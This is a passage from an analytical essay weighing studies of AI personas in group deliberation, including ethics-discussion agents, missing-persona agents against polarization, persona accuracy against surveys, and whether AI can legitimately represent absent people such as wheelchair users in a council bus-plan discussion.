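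Anyone who wanted to speak raised a hand, and the facilitator put the speakers in random order. The agents volunteered at a rate of 0.5, or about every second opportunity. The researchers had tried rates from 0.2 to 0.8, and test users found them all acceptable. But the users objected to large amounts of text appearing suddenly, so the final system delayed the agents' messages and limited them to about 150 characters.

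Before the study, the researchers listed three ideas that each persona should raise at each stage, then ran the agents without students to check whether the ideas came up. The list resembles the expected considerations recommended earlier for the bus panel. The agents spoke at every opportunity during the check, but in the real sessions they could stay silent. If each decision to speak was an independent coin toss, an agent with three opportunities would have stayed silent throughout one time in eight. The check therefore shows what the personas could contribute, but some groups probably heard less.

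The students rated their own ethical sensitivity before and after the session. Their ratings rose by 1.43 standard deviations for awareness of ethical issues and by 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. These are very large gains, but the study had no control group, and an hour spent discussing ethics without AI might have produced much of the same change. The students rated their agreement with statements such as "I can identify potential ethical problems", so the survey measured confidence more than skill.

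The students were less impressed by the agents themselves. They rated everyone in their group on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Rating | Other students | Care agent | Duty-based agent | Pragmatic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 3.31 | 2.99 | 3.03 | 2.91 |
| Diversity | 3.06 | 2.28 | 2.34 | 2.39 |
| Influence | 3.18 | 2.78 | 2.74 | 2.71 |

The agents did worst on diversity, although the researchers had added them to widen the range of perspectives. But the diversity questions asked about "creative or unexpected ideas", and a care agent can do its job by reliably asking whom a design excludes, even if the question surprises nobody. It is harder to dismiss the students' complaints in interviews that the agents gave opinions without reasons and accepted almost any point that didn't reject ethics outright.

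The agents also drew students' attention away from one another. Each student could question three agents and two fellow students, so about 60% of questions would have gone to agents if students had no preference. In fact, 79.7% did (59 of 74). Students asked one another the other 15 questions, an average of one per group. They explained that they could question an agent without worrying about causing offence. If the council added three agents to a residents' meeting, the residents might also talk less to one another.

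### Missing personas and group polarization

Group polarization happens when people who lean one way move further in that direction after talking to each other. If the twelve residents' average stance on the buses rose from +1/3 to +1/2, the group would have polarized. One explanation is that members mostly hear arguments for their own side. Another is that they adjust their views to fit in.

In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues tested whether adding missing personas could counter this. Their experiment at Delft University of Technology used personas built from a Dutch climate survey of more than 12,000 people. As in Flechtner's pilot, a model wrote one profile for each group of similar respondents. During a discussion, the agent picked the persona most clearly absent and looked for points that such a person would dispute. It then retrieved evidence from a prepared collection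 of documents and posted a counterargument with a card introducing the persona.

They compared this agent with an AI facilitator that summarized the discussion, pointed out common ground and suggested compromises. The facilitator drew on the same documents, and both agents ran on DeepSeek-V4. Sixteen master's students formed four groups of four. Each group held one session with each agent, on either compulsory energy improvements for homes or more wind farms in the North Sea. A session had five rounds, each with two and a half minutes of online chat followed by a half-minute pause for the agent's message.

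With the personas, fewer students moved in the direction their group already leaned, and most groups' average became more moderate. With the facilitator, two of the four groups became more extreme, most clearly one in which three of the four members opposed the policy at the start. Looking for common ground in such a group will mostly turn up reasons to oppose the policy.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is far too small to confirm it. If a coin toss had decided each group's direction, two out of four would have been the most likely result. Xia and colleagues ran no significance tests on polarization and call their findings descriptive. They also held no sessions without an agent, so the personas may have made groups more moderate, or the facilitator may have made them more extreme.

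The students rated the personas higher than they rated the facilitator for supplying persuasive arguments (5.17 against 3.98). The difference was smaller for relieving the pressure to fit in (4.50 against 3.86), and the personas made no difference to respect or empathy. The arguments seem to have mattered more than the personas, so the agent might have done just as well by posting the arguments without a persona card.

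### Representing absent people

A persona can prompt a group to think of absent people, or it can claim to represent them. Both could happen in the same residents' meeting:

| Message from the wheelchair-user persona | What the council would need to rely on it |
|---|---|
| "Who will lower the ramp on a bus without a driver?" | A check that the question is relevant to the plan |
| "Most of us would stop taking the bus." | A survey of wheelchair users |
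| "We accept the plan if staff ride along at rush hour." | Agreement from wheelchair users themselves |

An AI persona that asks about a wheelchair ramp only prompts the group to consider it, but if the persona accepts the plan on behalf of wheelchair users, it claims to represent them. Some projects do aim to represent people. *Filling the Empty Chair* (Blom, 2025) develops "digital representatives" to speak for citizens in policy discussions in Rotterdam, where election turnout ranges from 60% in wealthy areas to 21% elsewhere.

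An AI persona that represents people should at least hold their opinions. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared Korean personas with national surveys on eight policy questions. Across six recent models, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the human share by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. The personas also did poorly at reproducing which demographic groups were more supportive, with the best model getting the direction right in 51 of 110 comparisons.

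The researchers then built agents from the records of real people surveyed for a 2017 public deliberation on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Before receiving any information, 57% of the human panel members who took a side wanted to finish them. Among the agents, the share ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After the human panel's three-day session, 59% were in favour, but a majority of the agents ended up opposed with all six models.

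These agents were given only a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The Delft personas also included people's stated attitudes and arguments, so they had less to infer, at least on the survey's topics. They would still have to infer how those people would respond to something new, such as an offer of staff on board at rush hour. To test these inferences, researchers could put the same offer to the persona and to real members of the group and compare their answers. They should also compare the reasons, because caricature and flattening can distort the reasons even when the answer is right. Fulay and Roy didn't ask any business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them.

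Even a perfect prediction wouldn't give a persona the authority to agree to anything, because people can normally choose, correct or dismiss whoever represents them. In the system by Anthis and colleagues described earlier, the agent at least interviews the person it will speak for. When a model invents a persona from a transcript, there is no particular person to interview.

People may also discount an accurate message because it comes from an AI. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups, each with three members in senior roles and one in a junior role. In one condition, the junior member could privately send objections to an AI, which rephrased them and posted them as its own. Junior members participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. A follow-up paper, *Rethinking AI-Mediated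 Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), explains that the senior members discounted the messages as non-human, so the junior members felt ignored. When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, the atmosphere and satisfaction improved.

Participants can gain less from a group negotiation just because they are labelled as AI. In Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, 2,234 people played a game in which three players divided points by majority agreement. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled as human, although people made every decision. If wheelchair users' only representative at the meeting is labelled as AI, the residents may concede less than they would to a person in the room.

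### Prompting a group to think of them

The claim that personas prompt a group is easier to defend, because a persona's question can be useful even if no wheelchair user would have asked it in those words. The weak results for agents' shared reasoning in Flechtner's experiments also matter less here, since the residents do the reasoning. Jang and colleagues see more promise in using agents to bring out arguments than in using them to simulate a public, though they had no data on real people's arguments to test this use.

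Some evidence suggests that personas can prompt people to consider particular concerns. Two of the student groups at the assembly adopted questions about small businesses, and a student in the ethics study wondered, while looking for solutions, whether the care agent would "be satisfied with this answer". But neither study shows that the students would have missed these concerns without a persona, or that a persona works better than a simpler reminder.

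There is much stronger evidence for a simpler approach, which is to have people reflect on their views before the discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 391 groups of three to different preparations for a policy discussion. In one condition, each person spent seven minutes with a neutral chatbot with no persona, which helped them state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. These groups had discussions whose quality was 0.31 standard deviations higher than in groups that had watched an unrelated video, and 0.27 higher than in groups that had answered similar questions in writing.

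Before the discussion, the chatbot's users also reported understanding the other side's reasons slightly better, but this advantage had faded by the end. The scores call for a little caution because the same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, although the researchers checked its scores against another model and human readers. The chatbot improved how people argued, but the experiment did not measure whether they thought about people who were not in the discussion.

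To find out whether personas add anything, the council could randomly assign groups of residents to get no help, the neutral chatbot, a plain list of missing points, or the same points from personas. Readers who didn't know which help each group got would then count the relevant concerns of absent people in its recommendations. If the plain list did as well as the personas, the council should use the list, because nobody could mistake it for a representative.

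Wheelchair users should judge which concerns are relevant. A persona that keeps raising the ramp could lead residents to fix that and overlook a more important problem, such as how a passenger calls for help when the bus breaks down. The council should also record whether each group asks to hear from real wheelchair users. If groups with a persona ask less often than groups without one, the persona is replacing the wheelchair users it was meant to remind residents of.
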